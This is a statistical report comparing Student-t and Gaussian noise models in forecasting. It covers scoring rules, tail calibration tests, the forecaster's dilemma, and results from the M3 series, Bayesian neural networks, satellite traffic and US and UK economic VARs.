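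The log score responds most strongly to outliers, and the Student-t's advantage on it keeps growing as the outcome moves further from the forecast. The gap between the models' interval scores levels off once the outcome is outside both intervals, because both penalties then grow at the same rate. The gap in quantile scores levels off for the same reason.

The CRPS hardly differs between the two forecasts, and is slightly better for the Gaussian even when the outcome is 10 standard deviations out. At that point, both forecasts have a CRPS close to the distance between their centre and the outcome, and the small difference depends mostly on how spread out the central part of each forecast is. A comparison based only on the CRPS is therefore a poor test of the tails.

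*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, if the true distribution is Gaussian, a forecast that mixes 99.9% of it with 0.1% of a Student-t has a power-law tail, but its expected log score is at most about 0.001 below the best possible. A score can therefore show that one model assigned better probabilities to the observed outcomes, but not how the tail behaves far beyond them.

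### When one event decides the average

The log score's sensitivity is also a drawback, because a single outlier can dominate the comparison. If the noise is Gaussian, the Student-t forecast in the table scores an average of 0.043 lower than the Gaussian forecast. But it scores 8.5 higher on an outcome 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, which offsets the average loss over about 200 forecasts, or more than 16 years of monthly data.

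Suppose a test period has 99 months of Gaussian noise and one such outcome. The Student-t model's average log score is then 0.042 higher than the Gaussian model's. Without that month, it is 0.043 lower. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for comparing two average scores, divides the average difference by its standard error. With all 100 months, the ratio is only about 0.5 because the one large value also inflates the standard error, so the test doesn't find a significant difference between the models.

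A forecaster should report the average score difference between the models with and without the most influential month, and plot the running total of the differences. The plot shows whether the advantage came from one event, which appears as a sudden step, or from many forecasts, which produce a steady slope. If the event was a recording mistake, the forecaster should correct the data and score both models again. If it was real, the average without it is no fairer, because removing extreme outcomes favours the model with lighter tails.

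### Scoring only the extreme outcomes

Judging tail forecasts only on the outcomes that turned out extreme rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who always predicts disaster scores well, because the average leaves out the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrate this with a simulation in which part of each outcome is predictable. One forecaster knows that part and gives the correct distribution. An "extremist" shifts the same distribution upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all outcomes, the average log score is −1.22 for the correct forecast and −5.90 for the extremist. Among outcomes in the top 5%, the extremist scores better, with −1.88 against −2.30 for the correct forecast.

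The reversal also appeared in their test on US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model whose coefficients and noise scale changed over time had a better average log score (−0.83) than a simpler model with constant noise (−1.04). When only the weakest tenth or so of quarters were scored, the simpler model appeared better, at −1.63 compared with −2.02. For inflation, the same kind of selection made the CRPS of forecasts a year ahead look better than that of forecasts for the current quarter, which is implausible.

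*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts into groups by their outcomes causes this bias. Counting misses in each tail avoids it because the forecaster divides the count by the total number of forecasts. Grouping forecasts by something known in advance, such as the width of the forecast interval, also avoids it.

### Weighted scores

Weighted scores can emphasise the tail and remain proper. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011:

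∫ w(z)·(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

For the upper tail, w(z) is 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it. Every forecast still counts, because when the outcome is below r, the score penalises false alarms, meaning any probability that the forecast placed above r. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again had the worst score, at 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the correct forecast.

The censored likelihood score does the same for the log score. It equals log f(y) if the outcome y is above r and log F(r) otherwise, so it keeps the log score's strong response to distant outcomes but does not depend on how the model distributes probability below r.

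If no outcome in the test exceeds r, both scores automatically favour the forecast with less probability above r, whether or not it is the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues found this effect with 100 outcomes whose upper tail followed a Student-t distribution with ν = 4. They compared a Gaussian forecast with an equal mixture of the Gaussian and the true distribution. The mixture was the better forecast, but as the threshold rose, the weighted tests detected this less often and favoured the Gaussian more often.

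They also found that the ordinary log score was often as good as the weighted scores at telling two models apart. The theoretical reason is that the total difference in log scores is the log of the likelihood ratio, and when one of the two models is true, no test at the same level is more powerful than the likelihood-ratio test. Weighted scores are most useful when both models are wrong and the decision depends on one tail. The threshold should be low enough for at least a few dozen outcomes to exceed it.

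### Formal tail calibration

Scores rank models but don't show whether the better one is reliable. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate test for the tail, which checks whether outcomes exceed a high threshold t as often, and by as much, as forecast.

The occurrence ratio compares the number of outcomes above t with the number the forecasts implied:

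(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts underestimated how often extreme outcomes occur. For severity, Allen and colleagues take only the outcomes above t and calculate an excess PIT:

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

This is the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than y, given that the outcome exceeds t. If the forecasts have the right severity, these values are uniformly distributed. The severity check uses only extreme outcomes, but the occurrence ratio uses every forecast, so it can reveal that a forecaster exaggerates how often extreme outcomes occur.

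In the earlier example with shocks, a threshold of 4 is 2.7 standard deviations above the centre. At this threshold, the occurrence ratio is 3.0 for the Gaussian model and 0.87 for the Student-t model with ν = 3 and σ = 0.95. The Gaussian model also underestimates severity. About 74% of the outcomes above the threshold have an excess PIT above 0.9, compared with the 10% expected from a calibrated model. For the Student-t model, the share is 16%.

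Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts at 112 European weather stations. They corrected a weather model's output using either a logistic distribution or a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows heavier tails. Both versions looked fairly reliable in ordinary PIT checks, and the logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better. But the logistic version's forecasts of extreme rain were badly wrong, and it failed both tail tests at thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres.

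The heavier-tailed version did much better, but not perfectly. At 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.83 for severity and 0.04 for occurrence. These tests assume independent forecasts, which is doubtful because one storm can reach several stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small.

About 400 of those outcomes exceeded the highest threshold. A forecaster with 500 monthly forecasts would have two or three outcomes above the same percentile, which is too few to test severity. A more practical check for a single series is to calculate the occurrence ratio at several lower thresholds and see whether it drifts from 1 as the threshold rises.

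*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss function, which makes the check part of the fitting. A forecaster who does this needs outcomes that were not used in fitting for the final test.

### When held-out forecasts are scarce

A predictive check on the fitted data can expose tails that are too light even when there are too few held-out forecasts. The forecaster simulates many data sets from the fitted model, calculates a tail statistic for each, and compares the results with the observed value. Frazier and Wang (2026), in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference*, did this for regressions on data from 2,139 HIV patients, using the 99.5% quantile of the absolute residuals. The Gaussian model failed with a p-value of 0.00, while two Student-t versions passed with 0.47 and 0.51. A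 second statistic, which compared the overall size of the residuals with the fitted variance, gave all three models p-values above 0.5.

The choice of statistic matters a great deal. Tesso and Vehtari explain that the check's p-values tend to cluster around 0.5 even for a correct model, because the same data are used to fit the model and to test it. A failure is therefore strong evidence against the model, but a pass is only weak evidence for it.

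A forecaster who needs probabilities beyond anything in the data can also fit a separate model to the largest errors and compare its tail with the Student-t's. Carl, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Accurate Bayesian inference for tail risk extrapolation in time series*, use the generalised Pareto distribution for values above a high threshold t. If a share s of observations exceeds t, the level that a smaller share p exceeds is approximately

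t + σ_t·((p/s)^(−γ) − 1)/γ

where σ_t is the scale of the excesses and γ measures tail weight. For Student-t noise γ is 1/ν, and for Gaussian noise it is 0, so an estimate of γ provides a check on ν that doesn't depend on the centre of the distribution.

Estimating γ requires many extreme observations. With k independent exceedances, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + γ)/√k. For ν = 4, γ is 0.25, and it takes 100 exceedances for that value to be two standard errors above zero. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, getting 100 exceedances takes 2,000 observations.

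Clustered exceedances contain less information. If each one has a 50% chance of another in the next period, and no dependence beyond that, the variance of the estimate doubles and the forecaster needs 4,000 observations. Carl and colleagues show that treating clustered exceedances as independent in a Bayesian analysis gives posterior intervals with the wrong coverage, and they correct the posterior for the dependence.

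## Point accuracy: the gain to expect and the evidence from many series

Switching from Gaussian to Student-t noise usually makes point forecasts only slightly more accurate, often by around 1%. Both distributions are symmetric about the location m, so in a linear model the choice between them changes the point forecast only by changing the parameter estimates. Errors in those estimates normally make up a small part of the forecast error.

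### The gain in theory

Suppose the noise really is Student-t with ν above 2. The variance of a Gaussian model's coefficient estimates is then proportional to the noise variance, νσ²/(ν − 2). In large samples, the variance of the Student-t model's estimates is proportional to σ²(ν + 3)/(ν + 1), which is the inverse of the average squared pull of one observation. Dividing the second by the first gives the efficiency of the Gaussian estimates:

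(ν − 2)(ν + 3) / (ν(ν + 1))

The Gaussian model's efficiency relative to the Student-t model is 0.50 for ν = 3, 0.70 for ν = 4, 0.95 for ν = 10 and 0.99 for ν = 20. With ν = 4, a Gaussian model needs 143 observations to estimate its coefficients as accurately as a Student-t model does with 100.

Estimating the coefficients more precisely with the Student-t model improves the forecast only slightly. Let V be the noise variance, k the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. The expected squared error of a one-step forecast is about V(1 + k/n) for the Gaussian model and, with ν = 4, about V(1 + 0.7k/n) for the Student-t model. With 5 coefficients and 100 observations, these are 1.05V and 1.035V, so the Student-t model's root mean squared error (RMSE) is only 0.7% lower. Even knowing the coefficients exactly would lower RMSE by only 2.4% relative to the Gaussian model.

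The gain grows with the ratio of coefficients to observations. The table shows the reduction in RMSE from using Student-t noise:

| Coefficients per observation | ν = 3 | ν = 4 | ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

These figures rely on a large-sample formula, so they become less reliable as the ratio rises and the model starts to fit the outliers, as in the simulations by Ng and colleagues. An informative prior also reduces the gain, because it removes some of the uncertainty about the coefficients under either noise distribution. This reduction matters most for large VARs.

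The gain can be larger at long horizons if the model has to estimate a trend. In a random walk with drift, each value is the previous one plus a constant plus noise. An error in the estimated constant is added again every month, so its contribution to the forecast error variance grows with the square of the horizon, while the noise's contribution grows only linearly. With 100 observations and ν = 4, assuming Student-t instead of Gaussian noise reduces the RMSE by 0.15% one month ahead and by 2.3% eighteen months ahead.

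If the noise is Gaussian, assuming Student-t noise makes the forecasts slightly worse. A model with ν fixed at 4 has an efficiency of 0.89, which raises the RMSE by about 0.3% with 5 coefficients and 100 observations. This loss is less than half the 0.7% gain when ν really is 4. Estimating ν usually reduces the loss further, since Gaussian data tend to give a high estimate.

Differences this small are very hard to detect in a single series. For the example with a gain of 0.7%, the two models' squared errors differ by 0.015V on average, but the monthly difference has a standard deviation of about 0.24V. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,070 one-step forecasts, or 89 years of monthly data, so a test of both models on ten years of data will mostly reflect chance.

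Data-entry mistakes can make the gain much larger. In the earlier autoregression with one mistyped value among 100, the Student-t model's RMSE is about 5.5% lower than the Gaussian model's for later forecasts that start from correct data. But a forecaster who finds and corrects the mistake gets nearly all of this gain with Gaussian noise.

### A test on 3,003 series

The best evidence on point accuracy comes from Smyl and colleagues, who tested their exponential smoothing models on data from the M3 competition. M3 was a contest between forecasting methods, with results published in 2000, and its data have been a standard benchmark since. The set contains 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series. The models forecast 6 steps ahead for yearly series, 18 for monthly series and 8 for the rest, for a total of about 37,000 forecasts.

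The full model has three features that classical exponential smoothing lacks. Its noise is Student-t, with ν estimated separately for each series. Its trend can grow faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. And the scale of its noise can rise with the predicted value ŷ:

scale = σ·ŷ^τ + ξ

where τ lies between 0 and 1 and ξ is a minimum. With τ = 0 the scale is constant, and with τ = 1 it grows nearly in proportion to the series. Smyl and colleagues then ran an ablation, which means that they removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. One version replaced the Student-t noise with Gaussian noise and kept everything else, so it isolates the effect of the noise distribution.

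They used two measures of point accuracy. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, for forecasts ŷ_1 to ŷ_h is

sMAPE = (200/h) · Σ |y_t − ŷ_t| / (|y_t| + |ŷ_t|)

Despite its name, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 150 scores 40 and a forecast of 50 scores 67. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) avoids this problem by dividing the average absolute forecast error by the average absolute change in the past data, either from one period to the next or, for seasonal series, from the same season a year earlier. For intervals, the interval score was divided by the same average change so that series in different units could be averaged. Lower scores are better on all the measures.

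| Version | sMAPE | MASE | 90% interval score | 98% interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, Student-t noise | 12.29 | 1.30 | 8.70 | 15.89 | 368 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.41 | 1.31 | 8.74 | 16.11 | 298 |
| Constant noise scale | 12.29 | 1.31 | 9.54 | 19.81 | 422 |
| No global trend | 13.04 | 1.45 | 9.34 | 16.07 | 271 |
| Automatic classical exponential smoothing | 13.07 | 1.43 | 9.79 | 20.10 | 0.3 |

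Student-t noise improved the sMAPE by 1.0%, the MASE by 0.8%, the 90% interval score by 0.5% and the 98% interval score by 1.4%. We would expect the larger gain at 98% because the Student-t distribution has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

The other features had much larger effects. Removing the flexible trend raised the sMAPE by 6%. Keeping the Student-t noise but making its scale constant raised the 98% interval score by 25%. In a series that grows tenfold, a constant scale is a compromise between the small early errors and the large recent ones, so the forecast intervals tend to be too narrow, and the heavier tails did not make up for this.

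The fitting method also mattered more than the noise distribution. On the yearly series, a classical model with a linear trend had an sMAPE of 18.72 when fitted by maximum likelihood and 15.94 when fitted by Bayesian methods. This 15% reduction compares with 1% from changing the noise distribution in the full model.

The 1% gain is small, but random variation between simulation runs doesn't explain it. When Smyl and colleagues repeated the full model's runs, its overall sMAPE had a standard deviation of only 0.010, while the difference between the noise distributions was 0.12. It's less clear how well the gain would carry over to other series. Their significance tests compared the full model with other forecasting methods but not with its own Gaussian version, so a few series could account for much of the difference. Smyl and colleagues also describe the M3 series as relatively smooth, without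 large spikes. Student-t noise may help more on volatile business data, but this experiment did not test that.

The ablation also measures the value of Student-t noise only in a model whose scale already rises with the series. No version combined Gaussian noise with a constant scale and the new trend, so the results cannot show whether Student-t noise matters more when the scale is constant.

### Results by type of series

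In each cell, the first figure is for Student-t noise and the second for Gaussian noise.

| Series | sMAPE | MASE | 90% interval score | 98% interval score | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 15.18 / 15.35 | 2.48 / 2.50 | 17.38 / 17.24 | 32.64 / 32.36 | 50 / 38 |
| Quarterly | 8.87 / 9.02 | 1.07 / 1.08 | 7.64 / 7.65 | 15.95 / 16.18 | 541 / 241 |
| Monthly | 13.77 / 13.86 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 5.10 / 5.15 | 8.20 / 8.55 | 445 / 471 |
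| Other | 4.25 / 4.34 | 1.72 / 1.79 | 10.69 / 11.46 | 16.68 / 17.58 | 162 / 91 |

Student-t noise improved point forecasts in all four categories, reducing sMAPE by 0.7% to 2.1%. These are roughly the gains the efficiency formula suggests. For yearly, quarterly and monthly series, the predicted part of the model has about 0.1 to 0.3 parameters per observation. With that ratio, the formula gives a gain of 1.4% to 3.5% for ν = 4 and 0.2% to 0.6% for ν = 10. The comparison is approximate because these models are nonlinear, have priors and forecast many steps ahead.

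The "other" series fit this explanation less well. They are long relative to the number of parameters, so the formula gives a gain of only about 1% even for ν = 4, but the sMAPE fell by 2.1% and the MASE by 3.9%. Some of these series may contain outliers that distort a Gaussian fit more than ordinary Student-t noise would, but with only 174 series, the result could also depend on a few of them.

For yearly series, Gaussian noise gave slightly better intervals at both the 90% and 98% levels. The differences are below 1%, and a yearly series has at most 47 observations, which is too few to learn much about its tails. Smyl and colleagues describe the 90% interval scores for yearly and quarterly series as the exceptions to the Student-t's advantage, but in their reported scores Student-t noise was very slightly better for quarterly series and also worse at 98% for yearly series.

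Yearly series make up 21% of the data but contribute 44% of the total score for 98% intervals, because their scaled scores are much higher. Without them, the average score is 11.31 for Student-t noise and 11.66 for Gaussian noise, so the gain from Student-t noise is 3.0%, compared with 1.4% across all series.

Student-t noise more than doubled the fitting time for quarterly series, while for monthly series the Gaussian version was slightly slower. The Gibbs sampler, with its constant noise scale, took 3.8 seconds for a yearly series, compared with 50 in Stan. Its point forecasts for yearly series were about as good as Stan's, with a better sMAPE (14.89) and a worse MASE (2.54). Its 98% interval score was 46.97, 44% higher than the full model's. It is therefore a reasonable choice for point forecasts of growing yearly series but a poor one for their extreme intervals.

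### Heavy tails did not cure narrow intervals

The Student-t model's intervals were still too narrow. Over all 3,003 series, its 98% intervals contained 95.1% of outcomes, so 4.9% fell outside instead of 2%. Its 90% intervals contained 85.9%. The table compares its coverage with that of automatic classical exponential smoothing, which assumes Gaussian noise:

| Series | 90% interval, Student-t model | 90% interval, classical | 98% interval, Student-t model | 98% interval, classical |
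|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 85.2% | 79.2% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Quarterly | 78.4% | 81.5% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Monthly | 87.3% | 87.1% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Other | 92.9% | 88.4% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| All | 85.9% | 85.4% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The Student-t model's worst results are the quarterly ones. More than four times as many outcomes as expected fell outside its 98% intervals, and the classical model had better coverage at both levels. The Student-t model still had a better quarterly interval score at the 98% level, 15.95 against 16.71 for the classical model, because the score also depends on the width of the intervals and the size of the misses.

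These coverage figures show that a model with heavy-tailed noise can still produce intervals that are too narrow, even when it averages over the uncertainty in its parameters. The differences in coverage do not measure the effect of the noise distribution, because the two models also differ in their trends, noise scales and fitting methods. Smyl and colleagues give no coverage for the Gaussian version of their own model.

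Part of the reason is probably that the past pattern may not continue, as Hyndman said of classical models. If the trend of a series changes two quarters into the forecast, the next six errors may all be large and in the same direction. Independent Student-t noise allows for one or two large errors, but makes six in a row on the same side very unlikely. At the 90% level, heavier tails may even narrow the interval, as the comparison at equal variance showed.

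### Bayesian neural networks

Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, report larger gains from Student-t noise in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each. Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for such models, so they used variational inference, which searches for the closest approximation within a simple family, here independent Gaussian distributions. They compared Gaussian, skew-normal and Student-t noise (with ν fixed at 5) and trained every network from 30 random starting points.

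Unlike the others in this report, their models have no separate parameter for the scale of the noise. During training, the computer draws ten sets of weights, makes a prediction with each, and uses the standard deviation of these predictions as the standard deviation of the noise. The same quantity therefore represents both the noise and the uncertainty about the weights, so the comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary Bayesian models than the paper's title suggests.

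The researchers used two real data sets. One has 9,568 observations from a power plant, and the task is to predict its output from four measurements such as temperature and air pressure. This is a regression problem rather than a forecast. The other is German electricity demand, where the network receives 192 hours of data and forecasts the next 48. The table gives a selection of results, with mean squared error (MSE) for electricity demand in millions:

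| Task | Layers × width | CRPS, Gaussian | CRPS, Student-t | MSE, Gaussian | MSE, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 1 × 32 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 10.80 | 10.72 |
| Power plant | 8 × 32 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 11.66 | 11.35 |
| Power plant | 8 × 16 | 7.19 | 2.21 | 169.8 | 21.8 |
| Electricity demand | 1 × 32 | 1,973 | 1,686 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Electricity demand | 4 × 32 | 3,076 | 3,036 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
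| Electricity demand | 4 × 4 | 3,816 | 3,844 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

For the power plant, six of the nine network shapes trained well with both kinds of noise. In these, Student-t noise reduced the MSE by between 0.5% and 2.7%, and the RMSE by about half as much, which is similar to the gain in the M3 data. The improvement was much larger in the 8 × 16 network because most of its training runs failed to learn the relationship at all with Gaussian noise, while most succeeded with Student-t noise.

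An experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. Hsia and colleagues generated 3,000 observations from a cubic curve with Gaussian noise, so the Gaussian model had the correct noise distribution. In a network with four layers of eight nodes, the average MSE was 133 with Gaussian noise and 11 with Student-t noise. The data have no heavy tails, so better estimation from heavy-tailed data cannot explain this twelvefold difference. A more likely reason is that nearly all errors are large relative to the assumed scale early in training, and Student-t noise limits their effect on the weights, which can make training more stable.

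With 30,000 observations and the same network, training succeeded under both distributions, and the average MSE was 0.66 for each. The large gains in the electricity forecasts may also come partly from training. The best network for those forecasts had a single layer of 32 nodes, and its MSE was 25% lower with Student-t noise, far more than the efficiency formula implies for a well-fitted model. A forecaster who fits a regression or a VAR with a reliable sampler is unlikely to see a gain of this kind.

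Hsia and colleagues chose ν = 5 after trying five values on one artificial data set. The results for 5, 7, 10 and 15 were almost identical, but with ν = 2 the average MSE rose from about 1 to 424. They had set the scale so that the Student-t variance matched that of the predictions, which at ν = 2 makes the scale zero apart from a tiny constant added for numerical stability. The jump in MSE therefore does not show that very heavy tails are harmful.

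The Student-t model did worse in some of the small samples. With 300 observations, the Gaussian model had a significantly better CRPS in three of four network shapes when the noise in the data was Gaussian, and in one of the four when it was Student-t.

### Lower absolute error but higher squared error

In two of the nine network shapes for electricity demand, both with layers of only four nodes, Student-t noise gave a higher MSE and CRPS than Gaussian noise but a lower mean absolute error (5,272 compared with 5,410 in the 4 × 4 network). MSE and mean absolute error can disagree because the mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. When errors are skewed, Gaussian noise pulls the fit towards the mean, while Student-t noise gives less weight to the long tail and leaves the fit closer to the median.

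The artificial data with lognormal noise, which has a long right tail, show this most clearly. With 10,000 observations and the larger of two noise levels, a network with two layers of 128 nodes had an MSE of 93.0 with a Gaussian noise model and 94.8 with a Student-t noise model, but its CRPS was 6% better with the Student-t. Hsia and colleagues suggest that the Student-t fit moved towards the extreme values in the tail and the Gaussian fit did not. The weights derived earlier imply the opposite, since an extreme value pulls a Gaussian fit in proportion to its distance.

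The argument that the noise distribution affects point forecasts only through estimation error depends on the real noise being symmetric. If it is skewed, the Student-t and Gaussian models estimate different central values, and more data does not remove the difference. A forecaster who needs the expected value, for example to budget total costs, can then do worse with Student-t noise.

### Satellite traffic forecasts

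Vaca-Rubio, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *A Primer on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, compared Student-t and Gaussian distributions in networks that are not Bayesian. Each network takes a week of hourly satellite traffic data and outputs the parameters of a distribution for each of the next 24 hours, including ν for the Student-t. The researchers trained a standard multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) by maximum likelihood. A KAN learns a flexible curve for each connection instead of a single weight as in an MLP.

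| Network and noise | MSE | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, Gaussian | 7.01 | 1.83 | 195 | 84.0% |
| KAN, Student-t | 4.35 | 1.50 | 185 | 33.3% |
| MLP, Gaussian | 16.85 | 3.26 | 408 | 30.6% |
| MLP, Student-t | 21.02 | 3.18 | 385 | 45.1% |

Student-t noise reduced the KAN's MSE by 38% but raised the MLP's by 25%. It improved the CRPS of both by about 5%. The KAN's CRPS improved even though its coverage fell sharply, with its nominal 90% intervals containing only a third of outcomes. This is possible because the CRPS depends mostly on the centre of a forecast.

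The test was also very small, covering six satellite beams for one month. The coverage figures are based on 144 outcomes, or one day for each beam. Errors in neighbouring hours are likely to be similar, so the results contain less information than 144 independent forecasts would. They are too uncertain to show that either distribution gives better point forecasts. A KAN trained only to make point forecasts had an MSE of 4.53, close to the Student-t version's 4.35, so the Gaussian version may simply have trained poorly.

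The difference in coverage mattered when Vaca-Rubio and colleagues simulated a satellite operator that reserves enough capacity each hour to meet the 99th percentile of forecast demand. Compared with always reserving the maximum, the KAN with Student-t noise saved more than 50% of capacity and the one with Gaussian noise about 30%. But the Student-t version left the operator short of capacity more often, and they recommend the Gaussian version where continuous service is essential.

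## Economic forecasts through recessions and the pandemic

The M3 series are mostly smooth, so they could not show how much Student-t noise helps when an economy collapses. VARs fitted to data from the 2008 recession and the pandemic give better evidence. In both episodes, Student-t noise produced much better forecast distributions than Gaussian noise with a constant scale, and in 2020 it also kept the coefficients of a euro area VAR stable. The gains in point accuracy were smaller, and other changes to the noise also produced them. In one British data set, the point forecasts became many times worse.

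### Four VARs for the US economy

Chiu and colleagues fitted four VARs that differ only in their noise. Two have noise with a constant scale, Gaussian in one and Student-t in the other. The other two use the same distributions but add stochastic volatility, so the scale of each series' noise drifts over time.

The models forecast four monthly US series: growth in industrial production, consumer price inflation, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the return on the S&P 500. The data run from January 1959 to September 2011. From January 1970, the researchers refitted each model every month and forecast up to 12 months ahead, which gave 490 forecast distributions per model.

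In the model with Student-t noise and a changing scale, the posterior for ν was centred around 4 or 5 for industrial production and below 10 for share prices. It was much higher for inflation and the interest rate, so Gaussian noise would suit these two series once the scale can change. With a constant scale, ν was lower for all four series. A constant-scale model can only fit a turbulent decade as a long run of outliers, so it overestimates the weight of the tails.

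In simulations with Student-t noise (ν = 4), a Gaussian model with stochastic volatility overestimated the volatility by about 70%. Part of that gap is a matter of definition, because the standard deviation of this noise is 41% larger than its scale parameter σ.

The next table gives each model's RMSE relative to the Gaussian VAR's. In each cell, the first figure is for one month ahead and the second for twelve.

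| Series | Student-t | Stochastic volatility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.899 / 0.950 | 0.903 / 0.946 | 0.904 / 0.945 |
| Inflation | 0.994 / 1.050 | 0.993 / 1.041 | 1.011 / 1.065 |
| Share prices | 0.950 / 0.970 | 0.956 / 0.971 | 0.951 / 0.974 |
| Interest rate | 0.930 / 0.928 | 0.940 / 0.908 | 0.935 / 0.912 |

Student-t noise reduced the RMSE for industrial production by 10% one month ahead, more than the 1% to 5% that the efficiency formula gives for ν = 4 and 53 coefficients per equation. But a Gaussian model with stochastic volatility reduced it by nearly as much. Both models give less weight to months with large errors when estimating the coefficients, which probably explains most of the gain. The results are therefore weak evidence that heavy tails in particular improve point forecasts. For inflation, no model clearly beat the Gaussian VAR, and all three did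 worse a year ahead.

Canadian and German data gave similar results. For every series, the Student-t model's one-month-ahead RMSE was 0.92 to 1.00 times the Gaussian model's.

The forecast distributions improved more. Chiu and colleagues report average log scores as percentage improvements over the Gaussian VAR. They do not give the formula, and a percentage change in a log score can depend on the units of the series, so the figures are most useful for ranking models within a row. The first figure is for forecasts one month ahead and the second for forecasts six months ahead.

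| Series | Student-t | Stochastic volatility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 27 / 35 | 25 / −24 | 25 / 29 |
| Inflation | 35 / 47 | 25 / 36 | 36 / 62 |
| Share prices | 23 / 18 | 32 / 18 | 28 / 8 |
| Interest rate | 86 / 17 | 154 / 35 | 155 / 33 |

Student-t noise beat constant-scale Gaussian noise in every row. Stochastic volatility helped much more with the interest rate, which had long calm and long turbulent periods. For industrial production six months ahead, stochastic volatility alone was worse than the plain Gaussian VAR, and the events of late 2008 probably explain much of this.

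### September 2008

US industrial production fell by 4.3% in September 2008. Its monthly growth over the whole sample averaged 0.23%, with a standard deviation of 0.83%, so the fall was about 5.5 standard deviations from the mean. A fall at least this large would occur about once in 3.5 million years under a Gaussian distribution with this mean and standard deviation, and about once in 110 years under a Student-t distribution with ν = 4 and the same mean and variance.

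In the forecasts made three months earlier, the lower tails of both Gaussian models, with and without stochastic volatility, did not reach the outcome of −4.3%. Both Student-t models gave it a small but visible probability. They did not predict the collapse, but their forecasts would have given someone planning for bad outcomes some warning that a fall of this size was possible.

Stochastic volatility with Gaussian noise did even worse than the constant-scale Gaussian VAR, probably because two calm decades had lowered its estimate of σ, while the constant scale still reflected the turbulent 1970s. Such a model widens its forecasts only after the first shock. When production fell by about 2% a few months later, the forecasts of all four models covered the outcome, and their scores were similar again. The large advantage of Student-t noise for industrial production in this recession therefore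 came mainly from the first shock.

The scoring method probably exaggerated that advantage. Chiu and colleagues estimated each forecast density with a kernel method, which places a small bump of probability on every simulated draw and adds the bumps together. Beyond the most extreme draw, this estimate falls towards zero much faster than the real density. With 10,000 draws from a Gaussian forecast and a standard bump width, the estimated log density at 5.5 standard deviations is typically below −40, while the exact value is −16. For one-step forecasts, averaging the exact densities over the posterior draws would avoid the problem.

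### The failure on UK data

The Bank of England raised the UK short-term interest rate by 4 percentage points between the end of June and the end of July 1973. The Gaussian VAR's log score for that month was minus infinity, so the other three models show an "infinite" improvement over it. The infinity comes from the kernel method, because a Gaussian density is never exactly zero, though the exact score would also have been very poor.

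Forecasts of German inflation three months ahead have the same infinite scores because the price index fell by 2.07% in January 1991, a change 8.5 standard deviations below the mean. Chiu and colleagues link the fall to the recession after German reunification. A change in how statisticians compiled the index could also explain it. If so, a model scores better for allowing for a data problem.

The Student-t VAR gave the 1973 jump some probability, but its point forecasts for the UK were terrible. The table shows the RMSE relative to the Gaussian VAR's:

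| Series | Student-t, 1 month | Student-t, 3 months | Student-t, 12 months | Stochastic volatility, 12 months | Both, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.96 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 0.95 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Share prices | 3.06 | 2.15 | 4.31 | 2.11 | 1.00 |
| Interest rate | 12.82 | 7.98 | 8.59 | 3.03 | 0.97 |

Chiu and colleagues attribute this to overestimated tail weight. In their account, outliers such as the 1973 jump pushed the estimate of ν too low because the model's scale was constant. The problem was worse for the UK than for the other countries because UK inflation was very volatile in the 1970s and early 1980s.

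Heavy tails alone should not make a point forecast this much worse, because the noise is symmetric. The more likely cause is that the researchers used the mean of the simulated draws as the point forecast. A few enormous draws can move that mean a long way, as in the earlier example with ν = 1, and the researchers' prior for ν allowed values that low.

Two patterns in the results support this explanation. First, the Student-t model's log scores for the UK remained much better than the Gaussian model's, even where its RMSE was several times higher. For share prices a year ahead, it had the best log score of the four models but an RMSE 4.3 times the Gaussian model's. Most of its forecast distribution was therefore in a sensible range, even though the average was not. Second, the errors spread as errors from extreme draws would. One month ahead, only share prices and the interest rate were affected.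 By three months, simulated values of these two series had fed back into the equations for industrial production and inflation, and all four forecasts were poor.

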